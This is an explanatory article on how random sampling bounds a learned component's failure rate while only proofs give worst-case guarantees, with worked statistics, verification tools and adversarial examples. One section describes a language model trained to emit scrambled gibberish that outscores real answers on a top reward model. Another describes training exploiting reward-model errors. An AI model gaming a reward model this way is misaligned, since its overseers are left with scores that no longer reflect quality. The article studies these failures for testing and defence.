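# Random testing and worst-case guarantees for learned components

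## Two claims that are easily confused: "rarely fails" and "cannot be made to fail"

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network, such as one that labels photographs, one that advises a pilot to climb or turn, or a language model that answers customers. Engineers can check such a component in two broad ways before relying on it. They can run it on randomly drawn inputs and count the failures, which supports a claim about how often it fails. They can also try to prove that a stated set of inputs contains no failures, and a successful proof supports the claim that nobody can make the component fail with any input in that set. People tend to report either result as "safe", and the difference may never come up if nothing is searching for failures.

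### Why the checks concern single properties

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) contrasts machine learning with ordinary code, in which a programmer writes explicit instructions and general rules. A machine-learning system's control flow is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers test the result case by case. They usually have no written specification to test it against. Bollig (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that correctness for a program often has a natural formal statement, for instance that the program terminates. An image classifier is correct if it calls dogs dogs and cats cats, but it is extraordinarily hard to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig adds that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network any more. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial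 Intelligence*, ran into the same problem with the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects.

They specified the whole car instead: it should keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, a requirement that mentions no learned component. The alternative is to set narrower conditions on the component itself. Bollig gives two, robustness (a small change to a picture should not change its label) and fairness (a lending decision should not depend on sensitive attributes). Research has mostly focused on robustness around individual inputs. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying such systems, considers this focus a shortcoming of the field. When somebody reports that a network "has been verified", it is sensible to ask which property was verified, because the verification does not cover the rest of the network's behaviour.

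### The two claims as formulas

A *property* is a yes-or-no condition on an input and the component's output, such as "the advice does not steer toward the other aircraft". An input that makes the condition false is a *violation*, or *counterexample*. The *input region*, $X$, is the set of inputs for which someone claims the property holds. The *operating distribution* is the probability distribution of the inputs the component receives in use. The *failure rate* under a stated distribution $D$ is the probability that an input drawn from $D$ is a violation.

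"Rarely fails" is then a bound on the failure rate:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,x \text{ is a violation}\,] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

"Cannot be made to fail" has no probability in it:

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad x \text{ is not a violation}$$

A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof of this worst-case claim. Verification researchers often write the claim as an implication: for every input $x$, if $P(x)$ holds then $Q(f(x))$ holds. Here $f$ is the network, $P$ describes the region and $Q$ is the condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses this form. The most common region is a *perturbation ball*, which contains all inputs within a stated distance of a given input.

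A single bad input that turns up once in a billion draws adds a billionth to the failure rate, but if it lies in $X$, it makes the worst-case claim false.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how the claims come apart. Bollig gives one with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and three internal units:

$$f(a,b) = 0.24\,[0.33a + 0.2b]_+ + 0.84\,[-0.1a + 1.13b]_+ + 0.97\,[1.03a - 1.03b]_+ + 0.07$$

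Here $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A few trials suggest that the function returns roughly the larger of its two inputs, though this is not obvious from the weights. Bollig reports outputs of 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). We consider the property that the output lies within 0.1 of the larger input.

Suppose that in use both inputs always lie between 1 and 10. Then the middle bracket is always positive, the function is linear on either side of the line $a = b$, and checking the corners shows that the error stays between −0.006 and 0.063. This proves that no pair in the square from 1 to 10 is a violation, so the failure rate under any distribution confined to that square is exactly zero.

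For the input (10, 0), the middle bracket is zero and the output is 10.853, which is off by more than eight times the permitted error. The worst-case claim is therefore false over the larger square from 0 to 10, even though the failure rate in use is zero. The proof on the smaller square is still valid, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that square. If the input pairs in use were instead spread evenly over the larger square, about 3.8% of them would be violations, all in a thin triangle where $b$ is close to zero.

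If $X$ contains everything that $D$ can produce, a worst-case guarantee on $X$ implies that the failure rate under $D$ is zero. But even a failure rate of exactly zero does not imply a worst-case guarantee, because under a continuous distribution a violation at a single point has probability zero.

For a real system, it is usually hard to know what $X$ should contain. Specifications are commonly written in what *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system assumes that some conditions hold and guarantees others in return. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone all the ways that traffic might behave. They propose that the car monitor its assumptions while driving, so that departures from $X$ can at least be detected. Failure-rate claims are limited in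 a similar way. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a sampling-based checker for the compilers that optimize neural networks. The checker's verdict bounds the probability of a violation under one specified distribution, and *ProCerDCL* warns that uniform random perturbations are a test distribution, not the inputs a deployed system receives.

### Who, or what, does the searching

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) links the existence of a violation to security and its probability to reliability. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in practice, especially for large models in benign environments, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. That seems right for a component whose inputs come from weather or wear, where violations can still occur by accident. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang,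 Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that reverses its classification of a medical record after two misspellings. Misspellings are common in such records, so a failure rate measured on realistic records covers that case.

However, the argument depends heavily on the word "benign". An *optimizing adversary* is any process that searches for violations, such as a hacker or a user who keeps rephrasing a refused request until some version works. The process need not be a person or have any intention.

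Some robots, for example, choose actions by trying out many candidate plans inside a learned model of the world and keeping the plan with the best predicted outcome. If the model overestimates how well some plan will turn out, the search tends to choose that plan. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) describes planners that exploit learned models by finding adversarial examples, which are inputs that a search has crafted to produce errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often further optimization makes the result worse. Among the problems that some plan found during the search would have solved, it counts the share that the planner's final choice fails.

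Training can do the same. Developers of language models often train them against a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that exploiting the reward model is then part of the training objective, and that the "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for cases where raising the proxy score strictly lowers the true reward. This can happen without an attacker, because training can move the language model toward the reward model's errors.

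### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the distinction hard to ignore for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Among other networks, they studied small ones that classify MNIST images, which are handwritten digits of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. For each image, they approximated the smallest change that would make a given network mislabel it. One network labelled every training image correctly, but crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made it mislabel all of them. Random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. The pattern held on images the networks had not trained on. A similar network mislabelled 100% of these with crafted changes averaging 0.062, 2.2% with random noise of 0.06, and 2% with no noise.

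Anyone who tested these networks on randomly sampled noisy copies of images would have called them robust, and they were robust to random noise. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the violations form "pockets" that have extremely low probability but lie close to virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number even though a random real number is almost never rational. They offered this as a possible explanation and admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Theorists are still studying the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, examines it for convolutional networks, a standard design for image processing.

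The same gap appears, perhaps more starkly, in reward models, a much newer kind of component. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Answers written by GPT-5 scored +17.48 on average. Strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, averaged −3.42, and none outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. This random test suggests that the model recognizes gibberish. The researchers then trained a language model to raise the score, using a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary to turn its output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. All 800 resulting strings outscored the GPT-5 answers, averaging +43.78. A second scrambling method succeeded 97.6% of the time. The attack required access only to the reward model's scores, not its weights.

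### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to settle worst-case claims. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every question in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Useful verifiers can also be sound without being complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small calculation whose true result lies between −2 and 2, but for which a fast approximate method returns the range −4 to 4. That method has to answer "unknown" when asked whether the result always stays below 3, although the answer is yes. A complete verifier would eventually prove this, but it may need more time than is available.

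Huang and colleagues hold that attack techniques cannot directly certify a network, because an attack that finds nothing does not prove that the network cannot be made to fail. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote among the answers. Zhao groups it with the worst-case methods, even though it resembles a sampling test, because it aims to establish a *certified radius*, a distance around an input within which the output is guaranteed not to change.

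In the table a positive result means that the component passes the check.

| Method | What it takes as input | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The component, a distribution to draw from, a test for the property, a number of draws and a confidence level | The failure rate under that distribution is below a stated bound, with the stated confidence. Violations may still exist. | If a draw is a violation, violations exist, and their share of the draws estimates the failure rate. |
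| Attack search | The component (its weights, or just the ability to query it), an input region, a search procedure and a budget | This search, with this budget, found no violation. There is neither a proof nor a probability. | A violation exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the component on it. |
| Complete solver | The component's weights, an input region and a formally written property | No input in the region is a violation. | The solver returns a violation. If it runs out of time instead, the question stays open. |
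| Randomized smoothing | A classifier, one input, a noise level, a number of noisy copies and a confidence level | The smoothed classifier (the vote, not the original network) gives the same answer everywhere within the certified radius, apart from a small stated chance that the sample misled. | There is no certificate at the desired radius. A violation may or may not exist. |

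## What a random sample can prove

The argument that turns a run of clean tests into a bound on the failure rate is short. Suppose a component's failure rate under a distribution $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Each input drawn from $D$ then passes the test with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so $n$ independent draws all pass with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A tester who makes $n$ large enough to push this figure down to some small $\delta$, and who then sees no violation, can claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving for $n$ gives the zero-failure bound:

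$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so $n$ clean tests put the failure rate below about $3/n$. For 3,000 clean tests, this bound is about 0.1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean draws for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
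| above 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| above 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires 2.3 times as many draws, whereas demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate always requires ten times as many.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a component's true failure rate is above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty samples of 3,000 will contain no failures. The 95% is not the probability that the particular component being tested has a failure rate below 0.1%. To calculate that probability, the tester would also need some prior idea of how reliable such components usually are.

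### When some draws fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the argument to samples that contain violations. If $k$ of $n$ draws are violations, the upper limit is the failure rate $p_U$ at which $k$ or fewer violations would turn up with probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With $k = 0$, only the term $(1-p_U)^n$ remains, which is the zero-failure bound again. In a sample of 3,000, one violation raises the 95% upper limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, two raise it to 0.21%, and ten raise it to 0.56%. A tester who also wants a lower limit splits $\delta$ between the two limits. Three violations in 3,000 then give an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%.

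A test that allows no violations will often fail a component that meets the required failure rate. A component with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has a 78% chance of showing at least one violation in 3,000 draws. It is better to draw a larger sample and allow for some violations. About 4,740 draws with at most one violation, or about 6,290 with at most two, support the same claim (below 0.1%, 95% confidence), provided the tester chooses the number allowed before seeing the results.

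### Why the size of the network drops out

Neither formula contains the number of weights in the network or the number of input dimensions. Each draw either passes or fails, and the results behave like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, however the network works. The claim is about the probability that a random input fails, so the sample does not have to cover the input space. Three thousand images, for example, cover only a tiny part of the space of 784-pixel images. A larger network needs more computation for each draw, but the tester needs the same number of draws.

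The method is appealing largely because it requires little access to the network. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) assume only that the tester can draw independent inputs and run the network on them. A customer who can query a model but not see its weights can therefore obtain the same guarantee as its developer. The network may behave randomly, as long as its answer to one input does not depend on earlier inputs.

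The bound is also *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds for any input distribution $D$. The tester must be able to sample from $D$ but does not need a formula for it. If later inputs come from a different distribution than the test inputs, the bound does not apply to them without further assumptions.

A low overall failure rate on $D$ does not guarantee a low failure rate for every group of inputs within $D$. Suppose that one customer in a thousand writes in a certain dialect. A component that fails all of those customers and nobody else has a failure rate of 0.1%, and it would still get through 3,000 random draws without a failure about 5% of the time. Measuring the failure rate for the dialect requires sampling its speakers and counting failures among them.

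### Limits and designs chosen from the sample

So far, the tester has fixed the property before drawing the sample. Engineers often want to use the sample to choose something, such as an alarm threshold or the settings of a controller. Checking a choice against the same data that produced it usually invalidates the statistical guarantee, but exact guarantees exist for choices that depend on only a few of the sampled points.

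The oldest concerns *tolerance limits*, which the statistician Samuel Wilks analysed in 1942. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues apply his result to neural networks in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. The method draws $n$ independent outputs from a continuous distribution and records the smallest. More than a fraction $1-R$ of future outputs can fall below this minimum only if all $n$ draws missed the lowest $1-R$ of the distribution, which happens with probability $R^n$. So with confidence $1-R^n$, at least a fraction $R$ of future outputs will be no smaller than the recorded minimum. With $R = 1-\varepsilon$ this is the zero-failure bound, except that here the sample sets the limit. Covering 95% of future outputs with 95% confidence takes 59 draws. It takes 93 if the claim is that 95% of outputs will lie between the smallest and largest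 draws, because the sample then sets two limits.

The *scenario approach*, from control engineering, does this for whole designs. An engineer chooses $d$ numbers, say the settings of a controller, to minimize a cost while satisfying one constraint for each of $N$ randomly sampled conditions. Most of the sampled conditions turn out not to matter, because removing any one of them leaves the solution where it is. The few whose removal would move it are the *support constraints*, and a convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$ of them. Let $V$ be the probability that a fresh condition violates the constraint for the chosen design, and let $B$ be the number of violations in $N$ independent draws from a component whose failure rate is exactly $\varepsilon$. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*,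 gives the law for a non-degenerate convex problem with exactly $s$ support constraints:

$$\Pr[V > \varepsilon] = \Pr[B \le s-1]$$

The guarantee concerns the design computed from the sample at hand. The right-hand side is the chance that the sample was misleading, or an upper bound on that chance if $s$ is only an upper limit on the number of support constraints.

The right-hand side is the Clopper-Pearson sum with $k = s-1$, so fitting ten variables to the sample requires as many samples as tolerating nine observed violations. To show at 99.9% confidence that a design violates fewer than 1% of conditions, an engineer needs 688 samples with one variable and about 2,260 with ten.

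*Conformal prediction* pairs each prediction with a set of answers meant to contain the true one. In the common "split" version, a developer takes $N$ calibration examples and scores each by how badly the model's prediction fits the known answer. The developer discards the $r$ largest scores and uses the largest remaining score as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

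If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples and no scores are tied, the set misses the true answer with probability exactly $(r+1)/(N+1)$. This is because the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among all $N+1$ scores, and the set misses if that score ranks in the top $r+1$. With 99 calibration examples and nine discarded scores, the probability of a miss is 10%.

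That 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) distinguishes this average guarantee from the "calibration conditional" guarantee, which applies to the actual set, and derives both from scenario theory. For a given calibration set, the miss rate is fixed but unknown. Across calibration sets, it follows a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $N-r$. In the example, about 46% of calibration sets produce a miss rate worse than 10%, and the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the actual set's miss rate is below about 15%. To claim 10% with the same confidence, the developer would have to use the fifth-largest score as the threshold instead of the tenth-largest. Anyone quoting "90% coverage" should say which guarantee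 they mean.

Calafiore traces all these results to one mechanism. A fresh observation breaks the limit exactly when it would have been one of the points that determine the limit had it been in the sample. This gives the formulas above only when the number of determining points is known beforehand. In some procedures that number varies from sample to sample, such as when each calibration example has several scores and the threshold is a frontier through the best trade-offs. Inserting the observed number into the formula is then generally wrong. Calafiore also shows that the observed number alone cannot support a useful distribution-free guarantee, because the guarantee also depends on how that number's distribution changes with the sample size.

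### Tools that certify networks from samples

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, a tool that takes a property, a threshold $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. It answers "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the failure rate is at most $\theta$, and "no" with at least the same probability if the rate exceeds $\theta+\eta$. Between those rates, it may give either answer. PROVERO first runs tests that need few samples but can only detect a rate far from the threshold. It then halves the gap and tests again, stopping at the first conclusive result, so a network whose failure rate is far from the threshold needs fewer samples than one close to it.

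The evaluation of PROVERO covered 38 networks. Thirty-three classify MNIST digits, and the other five classify ImageNet photographs and have roughly 15 to 50 million hidden units. For each image, PROVERO sampled inputs uniformly from a perturbation ball and tested whether the share of misclassified inputs was small. ERAN, a sound verifier that Baluta and colleagues ran for comparison, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. PROVERO finished on those networks and was inconclusive in fewer than 2% of cases.

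On the digit networks, with $\theta = 0.0001$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, PROVERO used 80,424 draws per image on average, 687 times fewer than a method that estimates the failure rate directly to the same tolerance. That baseline is weak, because an ordinary binomial test meets the same two requirements with about 10,600 draws, passing the network if at most four are violations. With these settings, a "yes" rules out failure rates above 0.11%, but not rates between the nominal threshold of 0.01% and 0.11%.

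PROVERO records only whether each draw passes or fails, not how close the network came to an error. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepPAC, a tool that uses this information. For each wrong label, DeepPAC computes the label's score minus the right label's score, which must stay negative for the classification to hold. It fits an affine model (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) to this difference from random draws in the ball, choosing the coefficients that minimize the largest error on the sample, $\lambda$. The scenario approach then guarantees, with the stated confidence, that the difference stays within $\lambda$ of the affine model on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the ball. The affine model's maximum is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the total.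 If this maximum plus $\lambda$ is negative for every wrong label, DeepPAC passes the network.

In a worked example with two inputs, Li and colleagues take 2,182 draws for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 99.9% confidence. The fitted model peaks at about −10.51 and $\lambda$ is 9.82, so the network passes with 0.69 to spare. (They use a simplified formula for the sample size. The exact law would need only about 1,300 draws for the four fitted numbers.)

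The number of pixels matters again because each one adds coefficients to fit. For MNIST, a joint fit over all labels has 7,065 unknowns, and fitting them exhausted 10 gigabytes of memory even with a very loose $\varepsilon$ of 40%. DeepPAC therefore fits the labels separately, concentrates on the largest coefficients and recomputes $\lambda$ from new draws.

Li and colleagues compared PROVERO and DeepPAC on 12 MNIST networks by searching for the largest ball each tool would pass. In most cases PROVERO passed changes of more than 100 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, even though PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradients toward an error, had found violations at smaller distances. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the largest radius ERAN could prove safe and the smallest at which PGD found a violation.

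This is a good empirical record, but the theorem behind DeepPAC still only bounds a failure rate. The affine model is safe throughout the ball, but the network may depart from it on a share $\varepsilon$ of the ball, and a violation can lie in that share. PROVERO can help to rank images by how hard they are to attack, even if it does not find a safe distance. Baluta and colleagues found that, across images, the largest radius at which PROVERO certified a low failure rate correlated strongly with the smallest radius at which attacks succeeded (0.86 on average for PGD).

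DeepPAC needs only query access, and Li and colleagues tried it on a commercial image-recognition service from Baidu. After 49,600 samples, a photograph of a dandelion did not pass its check. The input at which the affine model peaked was a real violation, because the service labelled it "sky".

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) measures how far each output lies inside or outside an allowed set. If the worst sampled output is inside, the network passes. If it is outside, its distance shows how much the engineer would have to enlarge the set. In one example, a 99.9% claim at 99.9% confidence took 12,510 draws with a scenario formula and 3,800,452 with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. The inequality needs so many more draws because it estimates the whole distribution of distances to within 0.001, while the claim depends on only one point of it. The zero-failure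 bound requires 6,905 draws for the same claim.

Another example used a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing camera. With noise added to the images, the aircraft had to end up within 1 metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time, and it did not meet this requirement. The scenario method, with 126 draws, enlarged the limit by 1.25 metres, and the other method, with 381 draws, enlarged it by 0.9 metres. The smaller figure has weaker support because it comes from the 90% point of the sample, which the inequality ties to the true distribution only to within 0.1. Strictly, the limit it gives is guaranteed to hold only 80% of the time.

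ε-ProVe, a tool by Marzari and colleagues, maps where in the input space a property holds. It draws points from a box of inputs and records the box as safe if every output satisfies the property, or unsafe if every output violates it. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each part. "Safe" means that at most 0.5% of the box violates the property, and the 99.9% confidence applies to all the recorded boxes together. A single box would need 1,379 draws. Marzari and colleagues calculate that 3,250 per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes, and they used 3,500. Strictly, the calculation should count every box tested, not only those recorded, because each test could give a wrong result, but 3,500 draws per box are enough for about 41,000 tests.

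On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 78.5% of the input space safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method found 79.1% safe in 234 minutes. On one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ε-ProVe marked the entire region as safe after a single test. The sample alone could not rule out violations, but a formal verifier confirmed that the region contained none.

### How testers lose the guarantee

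All of this assumes independent draws. Suppose a tester checks 3,000 video frames from 30 drives, 100 frames from each, and the frames of one drive either all pass or all fail. The sample then contains only 30 independent results, and if none fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of drives fail. Real frames are rarely so uniform, so the correct bound lies between 0.1% and 9.5%, but the formula for 3,000 independent draws still doesn't apply. Prompts generated from a handful of templates have the same problem. The safe course is to count drives or templates instead of frames or prompts, or to draw more drives or templates.

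A tester can also lose the guarantee by stopping when the result looks good. Suppose a component fails 0.2% of the time, twice the permitted rate. A single sample of 3,000 draws has a 0.25% chance of containing no failures, so the test nearly always catches the component. But if the tester restarts the count after each failure ("that one was a glitch") and stops at the first run of 3,000 draws without one, the component is certain to pass eventually, after about 200,000 draws on average. The tester can still look at results early, but must allow for the added risk of error. Baluta and colleagues calculate in advance the largest number of tests that PROVERO might run on one question and give each an equal part of $\delta$, so the total risk of a wrong answer stays within $\delta$ whenever the procedure stops.

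Developers also tend to fix the failures that a test reveals and then rerun the same test. Suppose 5 of 3,000 draws fail, the developers train the component on those five inputs, and the second run is clean. If the component has merely memorized the five answers, the second run was bound to be clean, and the failure rate is the same as before. The developers can still claim only the 95% limit from the first run, 0.35%, and only if the repair broke nothing else. To claim 0.1%, they need 3,000 new draws without a failure.

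*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of reusing training samples to check a result. Its tool, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on labelled samples and picks out boxes of inputs that contain no violations in the training data. When the tool accepted these boxes without further checks, 3.5% of the accepted volume was wrong on a simulated lunar lander and 3.4% on an aircraft-formation task. Normally the tool draws new points from any box that holds too few training samples and discards the box if one of them fails. With that step, the error was 0.3% on both tasks, within the target of 0.5%. The scenario approach can correct exactly for reuse because it fits few variables in a convex problem. No comparably small correction is available for a retrained network with millions of weights, so a fresh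 sample is usually the only practical remedy.

Testing many properties multiplies the chances of error. The standard correction is the *union bound*, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr[A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_m] \;\le\; \Pr[A_1] + \dots + \Pr[A_m]$$

Testing each of $m$ properties at error probability $\delta/m$ keeps the chance of any wrong claim to at most $\delta$, however the properties depend on each other. For 100 properties and 95% confidence overall, each claim needs 99.95% confidence. At that level, 3,000 draws without a failure bound each failure rate at about 0.25%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 7,600 draws. Without the correction, a tester who checks 100 components, each with a failure rate just above 0.1%, on separate samples of 3,000 draws should expect about five of them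 to pass.

The correction is unnecessary if the same 3,000 draws satisfy all 100 properties. The tester can then treat "violates at least one property" as a single type of failure that never occurred in the sample. The rate of that failure is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, and so is the rate of each separate violation. The correction is necessary when each property has its own sample, as each box does in ε-ProVe, or when some properties fail and the tester reports only the ones that passed.

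Testing also requires a way to decide whether each output is a violation. For a language model, this is often a second model acting as an automatic judge, which may miss some violations. If the judge catches a share $q$ of them, the sample bounds $q$ times the true failure rate, so the tester has to divide the bound by $q$ to bound the true rate.

Suppose that the judge flags nothing in 3,000 draws. To estimate $q$, the tester gives the judge 50 outputs of the same kind that human reviewers have confirmed as violations. The judge catches 40, or 80%, but the Clopper-Pearson lower limit at 97.5% confidence is 66%. The clean run, also at 97.5%, puts the rate of flagged violations below 0.123%. By the union bound, both statements hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the true failure rate is below 0.123% divided by 0.66, or about 0.19%. That is nearly double the 0.1% bound that the clean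 run would give at 95% confidence if the judge caught every violation. The calculation also assumes that the 50 test cases resemble the violations the component produces. More draws will not reveal a kind of violation that the judge never recognizes and that the 50 cases do not include.

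## Why a low failure rate says little about an adversary

How well a component withstands an adversary depends on how much the adversary has to change an ordinary input to make the component fail. That change can be very small even when the failure rate is tiny, so even a valid bound on the failure rate is not enough to determine how robust the component is.

### A boundary that noise almost never crosses

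Consider a classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. A tester takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the photograph. The noise moves the photograph in 150,528 perpendicular directions at once, but only the movement straight toward the boundary can take it across. That movement is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many inputs there are. The failure rate $p$ is therefore

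$$p = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noise vector has length $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$. If 1% of the noisy copies fail, the boundary is 0.23 away, so an adversary who knows the right direction can cause a failure with a change 167 times shorter than the noise. Spread evenly over the inputs, that change alters each one by less than a sixth of a brightness step (out of 255).

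| Failure rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary | Clean draws needed to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3.0 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3.0 billion |
| 8 in 10²⁴ | 1.00 | about 4 × 10²³ |

Cutting the failure rate from 1% to one in a million takes ten thousand times as many draws and only doubles the distance.

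The tester could use stronger noise instead. At $\sigma = 1$, a flat boundary at distance 1 produces a failure rate of 16%, which a few hundred draws can measure. But this only works if the boundary really is flat, and counting failures cannot establish that. (Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because its certified radius applies to the vote.)

### How much depends on the shape

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured how closely several classifiers follow the flat-boundary formula, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a classifier failed on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most errors were at roughly the distance the formula predicts. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most,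 with errors farther away than predicted.

In one case, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The noise vectors had a length of about 31, while the formula predicts a boundary at a distance of only 0.25 from the original photograph. PGD found a "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.19, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

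This agreement is an empirical finding. If the errors formed a different shape, the nearest one could be much farther away or much closer than the failure rate would lead us to estimate. For example, if the errors filled all the space outside a sphere of radius 38.96 centered on the photograph, 1% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ would still fail, although no small change to the photograph could cause an error. If the errors instead filled a cone with its tip at the photograph and its sides 60 degrees from its axis, they would begin right next to the photograph. In two dimensions, a third of all random draws would land in the cone, but with 150,528 inputs, fewer than one in $10^{9400}$ would, at any noise level.

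Ford and colleagues found a real network that behaves a little like the sphere, an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small crafted changes but labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly at a noise level of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. A tester who relied on random noise would have preferred the ordinary network, even though it is easier to attack.

For noisy copies, as opposed to the clean photograph, there is a result that needs no assumption about shape. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* states that if a share $p$ of noisy copies are errors, then at least a share

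$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\right)$$

of them lie within distance $r$ of an error. With $p = 1\%$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and 95% are within 0.4. A flat boundary is the best case, and any other shape brings the errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

### Concentration of measure

The inequality is an example of *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set with more than negligible probability. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this in a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere each input is on.

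After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. This puts its failure rate on the inner sphere below 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. A search confined to that sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier on this problem with failure rate $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $-\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{500}$. At a failure rate of 3 in 10 million, this limit is 0.22, so a better network with the same failure rate could have kept its errors only slightly farther away.

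In another experiment, a network started from weights that made no errors and was trained further. Its average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Ordinary training optimizes average performance, and it can introduce new errors in doing so.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to any input distribution that is concentrated in this sense. Whether photographs are concentrated in this sense is less clear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

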